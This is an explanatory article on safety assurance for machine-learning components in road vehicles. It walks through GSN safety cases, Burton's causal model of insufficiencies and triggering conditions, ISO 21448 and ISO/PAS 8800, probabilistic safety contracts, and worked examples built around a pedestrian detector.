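# Building a safety argument for an AI component from the causes of its errors

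## What a safety argument is and how AI errors arise

An assurance argument, which many industries call a safety case, is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence meant to show that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. A test report alone is not enough, because the reader also needs to know why passing the test matters for safety, where the result applies, and what the developers assumed.

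It is hard to argue that a component containing a machine-learning model is safe. A camera-based pedestrian detector, for example, learns from labelled images instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It will miss some pedestrians however long its developers work on it, and they can tell little from its code about which ones. One way to argue for its safety is to start from its errors. Engineers identify the errors that could contribute to harm, trace each one to its causes, and match every cause with a countermeasure. This argument covers only the causes that somebody thought of, so it depends heavily on how complete the list is.

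### Setting the argument out

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for arguments of this kind. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. A goal is a claim, and a strategy describes how a claim follows from the claims beneath it. A solution refers to evidence. Context limits the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the author's reason for a step. Arrows join the elements and may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

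A small invented example, for the pedestrian detector in a car with automatic braking, might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe as part of the braking system |
| Context | City streets, day and night, dry or light rain, up to 50 km/h |
| Strategy | Argue over each identified cause of a dangerous missed detection |
| Assumption | The engineers have identified all credible causes |
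| Sub-goal 1 | Dangerous misses due to scarce night images stay below the agreed limit |
| Evidence for sub-goal 1 | Counts of night images by distance and clothing; miss rate on a separate set of night images |
| Sub-goal 2 | Dangerous misses due to headlight glare stay below the agreed limit |
| Evidence for sub-goal 2 | Track tests in which a radar backs up the dazzled camera |

Anyone who accepts the two sub-goals, the strategy and the assumption should accept the top goal, within the stated context. Test results support the two sub-goals, but nothing supports the assumption, and a single forgotten cause would make it false. Similarly, in an example from the standard, a strategy of eliminating all hazards rests on the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". SCSC acknowledges that drawing the diagram does not make the argument true, and that the reader has to judge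 whether the support is adequate. The diagram helps people who disagree with the argument point to the part they dispute.

### From root cause to harm

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts an older account of how computer systems fail to trace AI errors to their causes. A root cause, such as a gap in the training data or an unsuitable model design, leaves the trained model with an insufficiency, a weakness that can lie dormant for a long time. A triggering condition, some circumstance in the input or the surroundings, activates the weakness. The model then produces an AI error, an output that departs from what is correct or required. If the rest of the system does not compensate, the system acts unsafely and may harm someone.

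Suppose a manufacturer collects its street images mostly by day because its test drivers work office hours. The detector trained on these images is poor at separating dark shapes from dark backgrounds. No part is broken, and nobody notices the weakness in daylight. One evening, a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses an unlit stretch of road, and the detector reports that the road is empty. No second sensor corrects the error, so the car does not brake and hits the pedestrian.

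Engineers can break this chain at more than one point. Adding more night images addresses the root cause, as do other development measures, which developers apply before release. Engineers can also build architectural measures into the system around the model, such as a radar that also triggers the brakes. The radar doesn't improve the detector, but it stops the error from becoming a collision. Burton recommends judging design-time measures by how well they suppress the causes of an insufficiency, and measures in operation by how well they keep the remaining errors from breaching a safety goal. He adds that the analysis should record anything that could weaken a measure. For example, night images of a particular kind may be hard to obtain.

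ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers the end of the chain, where a hazard leads to harm. This happens only if the hazard occurs in a scenario where it can hurt someone and nobody gains enough control in time. An attentive driver might have braked for the pedestrian in the dark coat.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards. Its own definitions follow a software-engineering vocabulary, in which the error comes first, often as a human mistake, and the fault is its manifestation in the software, whereas in the tradition that Burton draws on, the fault comes first and leads to an erroneous state. The vocabulary for road vehicles is also still changing, and ISO is preparing *Road Vehicles — AI Safety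 — Part 1*, a volume of definitions for a planned series of standards.

### Which errors count

Most errors made by a pedestrian detector harm nobody. For example, it may miss a distant pedestrian in one video frame and find them in the next, or draw the box around a person slightly too wide. Only errors that can help cause a hazard, called contributing AI errors, belong in the safety argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, says that car makers must define enough measures to reduce the risk from contributing errors and must argue that those measures are effective.

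In Burton's account, an erroneous output is a safety-related failure when later processing compensates for it so poorly that an unsafe action can follow. Studying the model alone therefore cannot show which errors are safety-related. For example, a run of five missed frames may be harmless in a car whose tracking software can bridge ten, but dangerous in one whose software can bridge only three.

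Errors can also cause harm jointly. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant that steers under the driver's supervision, while a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention. One weakness leads the assistant to steer wrongly, and another leads the camera to overlook a distracted driver. Harm occurs only when both weaknesses coincide with distraction, because an attentive driver would correct the steering and a working camera would catch the distraction. An analyst who asks only whether each error could cause a crash by itself would discard both errors.

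The restriction to hazardous errors is older than machine learning. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly defended it for conventional software in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, arguing that safety assurance differs from general software quality and that the restriction lets developers concentrate their effort where it affects safety. They also conceded that tracing every error to a hazard may be unrealistic in practice. Deciding which errors are hazardous therefore requires judgement, and mistakes are serious because developers who wrongly classify an error as harmless will not look for its cause, add a countermeasure or consider it further.

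### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

The same three York engineers distilled what standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial equipment have in common. They arrived at four principles and a further one that cuts across them, hence "4+1":

1. Safety requirements must address the software's contribution to the hazards of the system. Some infusion pumps read one keystroke as several and could deliver 100 millilitres an hour in place of 10. A useful requirement names that behaviour. A general demand for correct software does not.
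2. The intent of the requirements must survive when developers break them down into detail. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw, banked to one side on a very wet runway, and failed to slow down in time. The software released the spoilers and reverse thrust only on certain readings of weight and wheel speed, and this landing did not produce them. Two people died, although the software had met its specification.
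3. The software must satisfy the requirements. Inadequate testing, particularly with false touchdown signals, contributed to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999.
4. Developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. After a restart, its software no longer recognised an accelerometer as faulty, though the device had failed some four years earlier, and it fell back on that device when the spare failed too.
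5. The "+1": confidence in all of this must match the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station a hard-wired system backs up the computerised protection system, so the software needs less evidence than it would alone.

These principles still apply to machine learning, but engineers lose much of what they use to meet them. For example, a team writing conventional software breaks the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" into ever finer instructions, and a reviewer can compare each level with the one above. For a trained detector, the team collects examples, and the training data takes the place of the detailed specification. Burton notes that the requirement doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance one must be detected, how much of the body a parked van may hide, or how many misses in a row the braking system can tolerate. Answering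 those questions helps, but the team still can't list the correct output for every possible image. The requirements therefore set bounds on behaviour, which Burton writes as a mathematical contract.

Bounds of this kind allow for errors in advance. Adding night images should reduce misses at night but doesn't guarantee a correct result on the next image, whereas removing a division by zero from a program eliminates that particular defect. Since nobody can prove correct behaviour for every input, Burton replaces the proof with a minimum probability that the system keeps within its bounds. Some errors always remain, and the argument has to include their number and kind.

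Inspection is also less useful for AI models than for ordinary systems. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes the models as highly complex, nonlinear estimators with up to trillions of interacting parameters. Engineers can assess the architecture of an ordinary system part by part, but they have no comparable way of examining a trained network. The established checks are still useful for the software that trains and runs the model, but they do not find weaknesses hidden in the model itself.

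This is why the argument relies so heavily on the fourth principle, that developers identify hazardous behaviour and mitigate it. Hawkins and colleagues introduced it to cover the side effects of design decisions and the development mistakes that requirements leave out. Nearly every weakness in a trained model is of this sort, because it is unintended. For example, nobody decided that the detector should overlook people in dark coats. Building the argument from the causes of errors is an attempt to meet the principle systematically, using error analysis to identify hazardous behaviour and countermeasures to mitigate it.

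*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the root-cause argument as a recognised type, but in a narrower form. In its model example, developers observed a failure, tested competing explanations, and deployed a fix that removes the hazard. A case for a new component must also cover causes that have not yet produced any failure. Burton's analysis works both forward from conceivable weaknesses to their effects and backward from test failures to their origins. The forward search is harder to finish because there is no observed event against which to judge whether it is complete.

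### Faults and insufficiencies

The model might also have missed the pedestrian because a memory chip corrupted one of its numbers. Road-vehicle standards treat the two kinds of cause separately. ISO 26262 covers faults that make electronics or software malfunction, both random hardware failures and systematic faults such as programming mistakes. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a function's specification or performance that can lead to harm even when everything works as built. A system that cannot handle an unusual road sign because no one put the sign in the specification has an insufficiency of specification. A sensor whose range is too short has a performance insufficiency.

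ISO distinguishes insufficiencies from systematic faults for a practical reason, though it grants that a badly trained model could be considered a systematic fault. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it. If the intended function itself overlooks people in dark coats, perfect execution will reproduce the problem every time, and two identical computers running the same model will give the same wrong answer. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. The argument from causes deals mainly with the insufficiencies and leaves hardware and programming faults to the older methods.

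### Known and unknown triggering conditions

Once engineers know that darkness and dark clothing together make the detector miss people, that combination is a known triggering condition. They can stage it, measure the miss rate and test a remedy. An unknown triggering condition is one that exists but that nobody has yet connected with an error. In an example in ISO 21448, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The particular combination of sign, angle and light that causes this may not be on any list of triggering conditions until the error happens in a test or on the road.

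ISO 21448 has separate clauses for known and unknown conditions, each with its own evaluation of the remaining risk. Engineers can test known conditions directly. They have to search for unknown ones through long test drives or varied simulation, then estimate from what they find how much remains undiscovered. Burton cautions that although system-level testing can uncover new triggering conditions, the complexity of the environment and the nature of the model limit what it can establish about the rest.

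Working on root causes rather than triggers may also reduce errors in conditions that no one listed. For example, a broader set of night images may also help with wet asphalt or a black umbrella at night. A developer who relies on this benefit needs to measure it with test data from conditions that played no part in choosing the images.

### Why the conditions belong in the claim

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. ISO's definition covers place, time, environment and the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and the capability of its sensors. In a GSN diagram, the ODD appears as context for the top goal.

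A safety claim that leaves out the operational design domain (ODD) can't be tested. If a developer says only that a detector is safe, no one can tell which tests would be representative, or whether a miss in heavy snow counts against the claim. A failure rate also means little without the operating conditions. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at night. It will miss 2.9 in every 1,000 if a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night, and 10.5 if half do. Burton points out that any measured failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and that nobody can know this distribution perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving. Stating the ODD does not supply the distribution, but it does define what the developers have to estimate.

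Narrowing the ODD is a countermeasure, and sometimes the only one that works. A developer who cannot fix the detector's performance at night can restrict the function to daylight. The restriction needs its own support, because drivers may still switch the system on after dark. ISO counts this as misuse, and developers have to consider it as a potential triggering condition if they could reasonably foresee it.

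### Found, countered, tolerable

A finished argument of this type contains three claims that are easily confused: the engineers have found the causes, a measure counters each cause, and the remaining risk is tolerable. Any one of them can be false while the others are true. The list of causes may be complete, but training on extra night images may only halve the missed detections when the target required a tenfold reduction. Every listed cause may have an effective remedy, but the list may omit reflections from wet tram rails. A fleet might also have a tolerable accident rate although no one understands the detector's weaknesses, but then there is little reason to expect the same rate in the next city.

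Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence. Completeness is supported by how the engineers searched and how seldom later testing finds something new. Evidence for a countermeasure comes from measuring its effect on the errors in question, ideally by comparing results with and without it. Tolerability has to be judged against a standard from outside the component. ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", which developers have to turn into an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres.

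The argument from causes does not show how to turn such a criterion into a figure for one component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for presupposing that someone has already divided the vehicle-level criterion into error rates and other targets for the AI component. The paper finds that this groundwork is missing for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself and the user must be ready to take over. A team working on such a system can measure its detector's miss rate precisely and still have no agreed target to compare it with.

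## Pedestrian detection and the table of causes and countermeasures

In 2017 Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed structuring the safety argument for a learned function around the main causes of its insufficiencies. Their example was a neural network that finds pedestrians and other objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid hitting them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes the approach as contract-based, meaning that the network has to meet a set of guarantees whenever a set of assumptions holds.

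The top claim of the 2017 argument is that the residual risk from insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable. What is acceptable depends on the rest of the car. A requirement on the network might read: locate persons from a distance X1, with a sideways accuracy of X2, a miss rate of X3 and a false alarm rate of X4. A faster car needs a larger X1, and a car with a good radar can live with a larger X3. Below the top claim, one sub-goal answers each cause:

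1. The developers have defined the environment well, and the training data reflect it.
2. The network keeps working when the environment drifts away from the training data. Clothing changes over the years, for example, and people may behave differently around automated cars.
3. The network behaves uniformly across critical situations, so that a barely visible change in an image does not flip the result.
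4. The network tolerates differences between the computers used for training and the computer in the car.
5. The network tolerates changes in the surrounding system, such as a camera that sits higher on a new model of the car.

The three engineers took these causes from earlier research on problems with machine learning, keeping those that apply to automated driving. They offered the structure as an example, not a comprehensive safety case. It does not specify how much each cause may contribute to the total risk, so two teams could both complete all five branches and still disagree by a factor of ten about how many pedestrians their cars will miss.

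### The safety contract

The 2022 causal model of Burton, with its chain from root cause to harm, adds a condition for when a component is safe enough. Burton treats the training data, the model's design and settings, the trained model and the post-processing as one system, written $M_S$. A filter that discards implausible detections is therefore part of what the developers have to assess. The condition takes the form of a contract, which Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, had already formulated:

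$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

Here $I$ is the input space, $i$ is one input, and $M_S(i)$ is the component's output for that input. For every input that meets the assumptions $A$, the output must meet the guarantees $G$. For the pedestrian detector, $A$ might require a clean lens, street lighting after dark and a speed of at most 50 km/h. $G$ might require the detector to find every pedestrian within 30 metres in at least one of any three successive frames.

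A guarantee can specify which objects the detector must find, and at what sizes and distances. It can also limit the rate of errors, the number of errors in a row, or the concentration of errors in one class of pedestrian. Burton also includes robustness against small changes such as sensor noise, and calibrated confidence scores, meaning that about 80 per cent of the objects reported with a score of 0.8, for example, should be real.

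The contract requires nothing of the detector on inputs that violate $A$. If the assumptions exclude fog, a detector that detects no pedestrians in fog can still satisfy the contract. Somebody therefore has to show separately that the assumptions are valid and that they stay true while the car is driving. Burton acknowledges that this is necessary but leaves it out of the model.

Burton writes the weaker requirement, a minimum probability of keeping the contract, as follows:

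$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M_S(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

$P_{ODD}(i)$ is the probability that input $i$ occurs in the operational design domain. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all inputs that meet the assumptions, and the numerator adds up only those for which the guarantees also hold. The fraction is therefore the probability that the component meets the guarantees when the assumptions hold. It must be at least the acceptance criterion $AC$. With an $AC$ of 0.9996, for example, the component may fail on at most 4 in 10,000 of these inputs.

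Weighting errors by $P_{ODD}$ makes an error on a common input count for more than an error on a rare one. It also makes the condition impossible to check exactly, because nobody knows $P_{ODD}$. Street scenes combine weather, light, clothing, posture, traffic and road layout in more ways than any survey could record, and the frequencies change over time. More data would help with the common scenes, but the failure rate depends mainly on how often the detector encounters the circumstances that trigger its errors. The developers do not know all of those circumstances, so they can hardly know their frequency.

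In practice, developers run the component on a sample of inputs that meet the assumptions and divide the number of failures by the number of inputs to get a measured failure rate $\lambda$. If $1 - \lambda$ reaches $AC$, they infer that the condition holds. This calculation gives every test input the same weight, as though all inputs were equally likely. If the detector is weaker in the dark, a test set with as many night encounters as day ones will overstate the miss rate of a car that seldom drives at night.

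Burton advises choosing inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the ODD. He also wants the sample to reveal failures, which means including edge cases, and these two aims conflict. A sample full of children stepping out from behind vans reveals more weaknesses than an ordinary drive through town, but its failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate on an ordinary drive. A team can keep separate counts for each class of scene and weight them afterwards, but the result then depends on how well the team has estimated the weights.

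### The bow-tie

Burton uses an analysis loosely based on the bow-tie diagram to find out where the failures come from. Safety engineers draw this diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers on each side. For the pedestrian detector, the insufficiencies of the trained model are in the middle. On the left are gaps in the data and unsuitable model designs, along with the development measures against them. The right side leads from the model's errors to the breach of a safety goal, with the run-time measures in between.

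Engineers can work through the diagram in two directions. Inductive work starts with a possible failure, as in failure modes and effects analysis, where engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the consequences of each. For example, the team might suppose that the detector generalises poorly to people in wheelchairs, then ask what could cause this, what the car would do, and which measures would address the causes or the effects. Deductive work starts with a failure found in testing. Suppose the car brakes late for several large, nearby pedestrians, who should be the easiest to detect, and the images show that all of them are riding bicycles. The team suspects that the training data contain too few cyclists, adds that cause to its list and looks for a countermeasure.

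Inductive analysis finds only weaknesses that someone has thought of, while deductive analysis finds only those behind failures that occurred in testing. Both methods could well miss a rare and unexpected cause. Fault trees and catalogues of known causes make the search more systematic, but they can still miss such causes.

Burton lists the difficulty of explaining a neural network's results among the factors that can weaken a measure. It makes checks on the network's output harder to design, and it also affects the analysis itself, because engineers have more trouble tracing a failure to its cause. In the bicycle example, the shortage of cyclists in the training images is only a hypothesis about why the detector misses them. It might instead miss them because they lean forward, or because bicycles in the training images usually stood parked and empty.

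### From error to countermeasure

Burton lays out the result of such an analysis in a table. Each row leads from a class of error to an insufficiency, its cause, a development measure, a run-time measure and a metric, and some cells are marked "N/A". The version below has the same columns. Its causes and measures come mostly from the work of Burton and his co-authors, but the pairings are illustrative:

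| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Development measure | Run-time measure | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Gaps in the training data | Stricter criteria for selecting data | Comparison with radar | Miss rate for each class of pedestrian |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor robustness | Overfitting or an unsuitable model design | Different training method or design | N/A | Size of image change that produces an error |
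| False alarm | Reliance on irrelevant features | Accidental correlations in the training data | More varied data | Plausibility check across frames | False alarm rate |
| Misleading confidence score | Poor estimation of its own uncertainty | Training that rewards only the right answer | Extension of the model to estimate uncertainty | Caution when the score is low | Gap between score and share correct |
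| Error on an unfamiliar scene | No experience of such scenes | Changes since the data collection | N/A | Detector for unfamiliar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs caught |

Misses appear in two rows because they can have different causes and need different remedies. A detector with poor generalisation fails on people unlike those in its training data, and better-chosen data may fix this. A detector with poor robustness may recognise a pedestrian in one image but miss the same pedestrian when the image is slightly darker or noisier. One cause is overfitting, where the model learns accidental details of its training images along with the features that matter. More images of the same kind may not help much, so the developers change the training method or the model's design.

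False alarms, which can make a car brake when no pedestrian is there, also belong in the table. According to *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (2023), they can cause sudden jerks and even rear crashes.

A plausibility check can remove a false detection that appears in only one frame, but it may also briefly suppress a real child who runs out from behind a van, so a measure against false alarms can increase missed detections. The radar comparison has the opposite side effect, because a car that brakes whenever either sensor detects a person will brake unnecessarily more often. Burton therefore treats safety assurance as an optimisation problem, in which one model has to satisfy several safety goals whose criteria may conflict.

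The metrics are in different units. The team can calculate a failure rate directly from the miss rate for each class of pedestrian if it knows how often each class occurs. It cannot estimate misses per thousand pedestrians from a robustness metric, such as the detector's tolerance of a 5 per cent change in brightness, without also knowing how often brightness changes by more than that on the road.

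An "N/A" can mean that a measure is unnecessary, that it is impossible, or that nobody has found one, and these meanings have very different consequences for safety. In the robustness row above, it means the team has no run-time check whose effect on these errors it can demonstrate, so the development measure alone has to reduce them to a tolerable rate. In the row on unfamiliar scenes, the development measure is "N/A" because nobody can collect images of vehicles or clothing that do not exist yet. The car's safety in those scenes depends on a run-time detector, and perhaps on later retraining. An "N/A" in the metric column would be worse than either, because the team could not tell whether its measures had worked.

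### Four categories of evidence

The table shows what the developers intend to do. To show that it is enough, Burton distinguishes four categories of evidence.

Direct measurement of the failure rate is the simplest approach. It treats the component as a black box and counts how often the output breaks the contract. Failures tend to cluster around the model's weak points, so even a large sample will give too low a rate if it happens to miss a cluster. The lower the tolerable failure rate, the more precise the estimate has to be.

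Burton's next category is targeted tests of particular insufficiencies. Developers can distort images step by step to test robustness, or compare confidence scores with the share of correct detections. For some properties, a mathematical proof can cover all small changes to a given image. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the result, may help engineers understand a failure. Burton gives heat maps a supporting role because they do not necessarily measure a property that leads to unsafe errors.

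Run-time measures address the errors that remain in the finished model. As evidence for a measure, developers have to establish what share of hazardous errors it catches, separately for each class of error. Some measures add an output to the model, such as an estimate of its uncertainty. Others check whether the output is plausible or repeat the detection with another sensor. The car can also drive more slowly in certain weather, which loosens the requirements on the detector.

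Design-time evidence, the last category, covers what developers do to the model before release: choosing a suitable technique, setting criteria for the training data, improving the design, or narrowing the conditions of use. Burton validates these measures through direct measurement and targeted tests. Better training data therefore support the safety argument when the failure rate falls or the model becomes more robust. Either result shows that the model has improved, but if the new version includes several changes, developers cannot tell from the result alone which of them was responsible.

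No single category is normally sufficient. Burton envisages a cycle in which the team gathers evidence, finds the argument too weak, improves the model or its surroundings, and measures again. For many applications, he expects this cycle to produce a convincing argument only if the developers restrict the scenarios or accept that the function will sometimes be unavailable.

### Combining the targets

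The safety argument brings the evidence together in one condition. For each property or class of error $k$, the developers choose a sample $S_k$ of inputs that meet the assumptions. They then set two thresholds:

$$\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n} \bigl( E_k(S_k, M_M) \ge VT_k \;\wedge\; OT_k(S_k, M_M) \ge DC_k \bigr) \;\Rightarrow_{ind}\; P(G \mid A) \ge AC$$

$M_M$ is the trained model without its post-processing. $E_k$ is the result of a test on the model, such as the share of pedestrians in dark clothing that it finds, and $VT_k$ is the validation target for that test. $OT_k$ is the share of the model's errors of class $k$ that the run-time measures detect, and it has to reach the required diagnostic coverage, $DC_k$. If the component meets both thresholds for every $k$, the developers infer that it fulfils its guarantees with a probability of at least $AC$.

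The formula gives no rule for choosing the thresholds. A team could set them all too low, pass every test and still miss far too many pedestrians. The team needs a calculation linking the thresholds to the acceptance criterion, most obviously by adding up the errors that remain from each cause after countermeasures.

The numbers in this example are invented. An encounter is one pedestrian in the path of the car, and the target is at most 0.0004 uncorrected misses per encounter. Poor generalisation makes the detector miss 0.002 pedestrians per encounter, and a comparison with radar catches 95 per cent of these misses. Poor robustness causes another 0.0005 misses per encounter, and no run-time check catches these.

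| Cause | Misses by the detector | Caught at run time | Remaining | Remaining after better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | 0.0020 | 95% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Poor robustness | 0.0005 | 0% | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 0.0025 | | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |

The remaining total of 0.0006 is above the target. Although poor generalisation causes four times as many misses as poor robustness, improving the radar comparison would not be enough to meet the target. Even if the comparison caught every miss it was meant to catch, the 0.0005 from poor robustness would exceed the target by itself. Better training that cuts the robustness figure to 0.0002 would bring the total to 0.0003, which meets the target. A new run-time check could also meet the target if it caught at least 40 per cent of the robustness misses.

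The calculation is useful for deciding where to work, but it depends on several assumptions, including that the radar performs as well on the road as in the tests. With the improved training, the radar's coverage can fall to 90 per cent before the total exceeds the target. Suppose a fifth of the generalisation misses happen in crowded scenes where the radar catches only half of them, while it catches 95 per cent of the rest. Its overall coverage is then 86 per cent, and the remaining misses add up to 0.00048, which exceeds the target. If the test scenes contained few crowds, the developers would not notice the problem.

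The zero for robustness is cautious. A radar works the same way whatever caused the camera to miss somebody, so it would probably catch some of these misses too. But zero is the right choice until someone measures the radar's effect on misses of this kind, because the 95 per cent applies to the errors in the sample, and the developers cannot simply assume that it holds for errors with another cause.

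The sum also treats the causes as separate. If a miss appears under both headings, it is counted twice and the total is too high, which makes the estimate conservative. Interactions between causes can make the total too low. For example, the detector may find people in dark coats in clear images and people in bright coats in noisy images, but miss people in dark coats in noisy images. If the team tests generalisation only on clean images and robustness only on familiar pedestrians, neither test will include this combination.

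Better training may also change the other row, because a method that makes the model less sensitive to noise may make it less sensitive to faint outlines at night. If the generalisation misses more than doubled, the total would exceed the target again, so the developers have to repeat both measurements on the new model.

The sum omits errors from any cause missing from the table. The example leaves room for an unlisted cause of up to 0.0001 per encounter. To look for one, the team can measure the error rate of the whole finished component and compare it with the predicted 0.0003. Rejecting a rate of 0.0004 at the usual 95 per cent level would require about 7,500 independent encounters without an uncorrected miss. A component with a true rate of 0.0003 would have only about a one in ten chance of passing that test, so the team would need to run many more encounters and allow for a few misses.

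### The step from evidence to an acceptable failure rate

The small "ind" under the arrow in Burton's condition stands for "inductive". Every test result could be correct and the conclusion still false, because the results cover samples and selected properties, while the conclusion covers all inputs in the ODD. Burton calls the step from results to conclusion a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible. He says this requires developers to argue that the properties they test correlate clearly with the remaining safety-related failures, and that their methods measure those properties accurately.

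Burton and Herd examine where such an argument for a pedestrian detector is weakest. They separate three things a reader has to believe: the stated context is right, the evidence is sound, and the sub-claims support the claim above them. Statistics can help with some doubts, such as how far chance has distorted a measured rate. They help much less with doubts about whether the sample resembles real road conditions, and hardly at all if the engineers misunderstand how the detector and its environment behave. In the worked example, a thousand radar tests would give an equally narrow range around the 95 per cent whether or not they included crowds.

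Burton and Herd doubt that anyone can completely define "pedestrian", and without a complete definition the developers cannot show that their data cover the input space. One of their proposed remedies is to simplify the requirement so that the system must detect all obstacles, human or not. This removes one source of doubt about the specification, but the developers still have to show that the system detects the obstacles.

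In the seminar talk *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) asked whether developers have addressed all possible causes of insufficiencies, and rated the uncertainty about this as severe. The causes are entangled, so engineers observe the errors but only partly observe what produced them. He recommended systematic analysis together with targeted experiments, which should improve the list of causes but not show that it is complete.

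A team that wants credit for a run-time detector of unfamiliar inputs must show that such inputs cause a relevant share of the errors and that the detector recognises them. Burton and Herd point out that this is difficult because it requires a precise boundary between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, which is hard to draw, and because unfamiliar scenes are rare. The errors they cause are also hard to separate from errors with other causes. If the car misses a person on an unusual type of scooter at dusk, the cause may be the scooter, the dusk or both. Burton and Herd suggest experiments to establish whether unfamiliar inputs lead to errors and how often they occur in operation.

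### Does a measure act on its cause?

Each row of the table implies that the developers' measure reduced a particular cause of error and that the errors fell as a result. A lower error rate after the measure is weak evidence for this claim. Suppose a team blames its misses on dark clothing, adds 10,000 images of people in dark clothing, and sees the misses fall by half. The new images might have helped because of the clothing, because most of them show night scenes, or because 10,000 more images of any kind would have improved the detector.

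*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) tested whether a suspected attribute was likely to have caused a model's errors. The study used simulated street scenes with detailed labels and a model that assigns every pixel in an image to a category. The model performed worse on some simulated pedestrian figures than on others, which would normally lead engineers to blame the figure. The researchers found that the type of figure was the likely cause in only some cases. In the others, a developer who collected more data on the figures the model handled poorly might have been addressing the wrong cause.

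The result comes from one example in simulation, where every attribute of a scene is recorded. Real images seldom have such detailed labels, so the same check is harder on them. Still, the example shows that a performance gap between two groups of pedestrians is not enough evidence to fill in the "cause" column.

For the dark-clothing example, a better experiment would begin with pairs of scenes that differ only in the colour of a pedestrian's coat. If the detector finds the person in the bright coat but misses the one in the dark coat, the colour affects detection. The team would then train two new versions of the detector, one with the 10,000 images of dark clothing and one with 10,000 other images that match them in light and location. If the countermeasure acts on its supposed cause, the first version should improve more than the second, mainly at detecting people in dark clothing. The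 team should test both versions on scenes not used in training. Because training involves chance, the team should also repeat it several times before drawing conclusions from a small difference.

Such tests are still needed when the explanation is built into the model. Some models first recognise concepts that people can name, such as a head or a leg, and then base their decision on those concepts. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, warn that the predicted concepts may not come from the corresponding features in the image. If heads and legs nearly always appear together in the training images, a model can report a leg because it has detected a head. This error will not show until the model processes an image of a person whose legs are hidden, for example behind a low wall.

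For conditions that the team has tested thoroughly, a well-measured failure rate needs little support from a theory of causes. A car that misses fewer pedestrians there is safer, whatever the reason. But Burton introduced the causes because direct measurement has limits. The tolerable failure rates are low, the failures cluster, and nobody knows the distribution of inputs. Developers therefore rely on the causal claim to extend a result from tested scenes to untested ones. If the extra images worked because of the clothing, they should also help in a city whose street lighting differs from that in the training images, but they may not if they worked because of the lighting.

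Burton asks researchers who propose a safety method to demonstrate its effect on both the property it is meant to improve and the overall rate of safety-related failures. If a training method raises a robustness score, for example, the developers must also show that the car misses fewer pedestrians because of it.

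## Stop-sign detection under the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which turns a causal model much like Burton's into requirements for car makers. It applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. A month later BSI, the British standards body, published the use case by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, which applies the specification to a stop-sign detector.

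According to *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a set of slides from a software vendor and a safety consultancy, ISO/PAS 8800 limits safety to physical injury and damage to health, leaving out ethics and long-term concerns. It traces the functional insufficiencies of an AI component to the data, the design, and the specification of requirements.

### What developers have to do

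Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project writes its own assurance argument rather than following a fixed process for making an AI component safe. ISO explains that applications vary too widely, and techniques change too fast, for detailed requirements that would lead to an acceptably low residual risk. Clause 8 covers the context of the argument, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and the evaluation of the result. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a guide from a maker of simulation software, places work on the argument at the start of the lifecycle, when it can still influence the requirements.

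Clause 10 requires developers to counter contributing AI errors and to argue that the countermeasures work. According to Hawkins, they also have to check whether differences between the development computers and the computer in the car affect safety. In a draft from August 2024, ISO lists redundant architectures, robust training, calibrated confidence scores, artificial variation of the data and monitoring of the surroundings as possible measures. Clause 10 calls for "sufficient" measures, and each project's developers have to establish what is sufficient.

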